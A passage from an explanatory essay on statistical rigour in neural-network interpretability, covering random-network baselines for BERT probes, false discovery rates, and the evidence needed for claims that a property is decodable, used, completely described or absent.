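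The test changed some of the conclusions about BERT. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the differences were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common label.

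The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as evidence that it is true is a common misreading of statistical tests, according to *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024). More random copies, or a better way of combining the token vectors than averaging them, might reveal a difference.

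### What passing the test does not show

A finding with p = 0.01 can have more than a 1% chance of being false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and the test detects 80 of these. At a limit of 0.01, about nine of the 900 false claims will also pass, so about 10% of the 89 claims that pass are false.

Passing a comparison with randomly weighted networks shows only that the trained network's score would be unusual among them. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, that the explanation is the only one that fits, or which part of training was responsible. Méloux and colleagues call removing such false findings "a very low bar".

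The choice of random comparison also matters. Shuffling the sentence labels tests whether the activations contain any information about sentiment, and a random network can pass that test. To study how a language model represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept its word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors already contained some geographical information, so this comparison tested what the later layers added. The last layers did significantly better than their random counterparts.

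Sometimes the concepts need to be randomised instead of the weights. Kiho Park and colleagues had reported right angles between related concepts. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Satvik Golechha and colleagues found the same structure in random, meaningless sets of concepts. This happens because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. A test with random weights wouldn't necessarily have revealed this.

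### Two replies

One reply is that an incomplete description can still be useful, and Lampinen and colleagues accept this about their own examples. The easy property is part of what the network computes, and interventions confirm its role. Networks that share only the easy property look similar because part of their computation is the same. The results count against treating the most visible features as the whole explanation.

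The other reply, which Méloux and colleagues accept, is that we should judge an explanation by what it lets us predict and control. They don't think a network has a single correct explanation, because someone who wants to predict its errors may need a different one from someone who wants to change its behaviour. But once a researcher has fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, how well each explanation does is a matter of fact. The network with both solutions to XOR supports this view, since either small circuit is enough to predict the intact network's answers, but neither is enough to predict the effects of damage.

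Prediction and control can't be the only standard. Jonas and Kording could predict the state of every transistor with their simulation and change any transistor at will, but they still didn't think the simulation amounted to understanding the chip. Méloux and colleagues also want explanations simple enough for a person to follow. This rules out more candidates, but a simple explanation may leave out a feature that matters only on difficult inputs.

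### Four different claims

Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic needs an interpretation, a clear connection between the number and the question someone wants to answer. Researchers who say a network "represents" a property may be making one of several claims, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable. | A simple probe predicts it on new inputs better than suitable controls do. |
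| The network uses the property. | Changing the property in the activations changes the output as predicted, while other changes of the same size do not. |
| The list of features is complete. | The features on the list are enough to reproduce all the behaviour in question, including on difficult inputs. |
| The property is absent. | Inputs that differ only in this property have the same activation vector. |

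The controls needed for the first claim depend on its wording. If a researcher claims only that a layer contains information about sentiment, it is enough for the probe to do better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. If the researcher claims that training put the information there, the probe must also do better on the trained network than on networks with random weights.

For the second claim, the altered activations should stay close to ones the network normally produces, because a very large change may alter the output by pushing the layer into a state that no real input would cause.

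To test whether a description is complete, researchers can keep the features it lists, remove everything else and see what stops working. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components, accuracy on the hard output fell to chance, so those components were not a complete description. McCoy and colleagues tested their tensor product formula similarly, by substituting its vectors for a network's own. Passing such a test shows that a description is complete only for the inputs and behaviours tested. If the test of the network with 32 inputs had checked only the easy output, the first two components would have passed.

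It is usually hardest to show that information is absent from a hidden layer. Solution B to XOR gives 00 and 11 the same hidden vector, so the layer has lost the distinction between them, but in a large network with continuous activations, different inputs rarely have exactly the same vector. A failed probe is only weak evidence of absence, as the encrypted numbers show. A researcher can make the narrower claim that a certain kind of probe cannot decode the property from a certain amount of data. This claim is better supported if the same probe can find an equally complex property that is known to be present and explains just as little variance.
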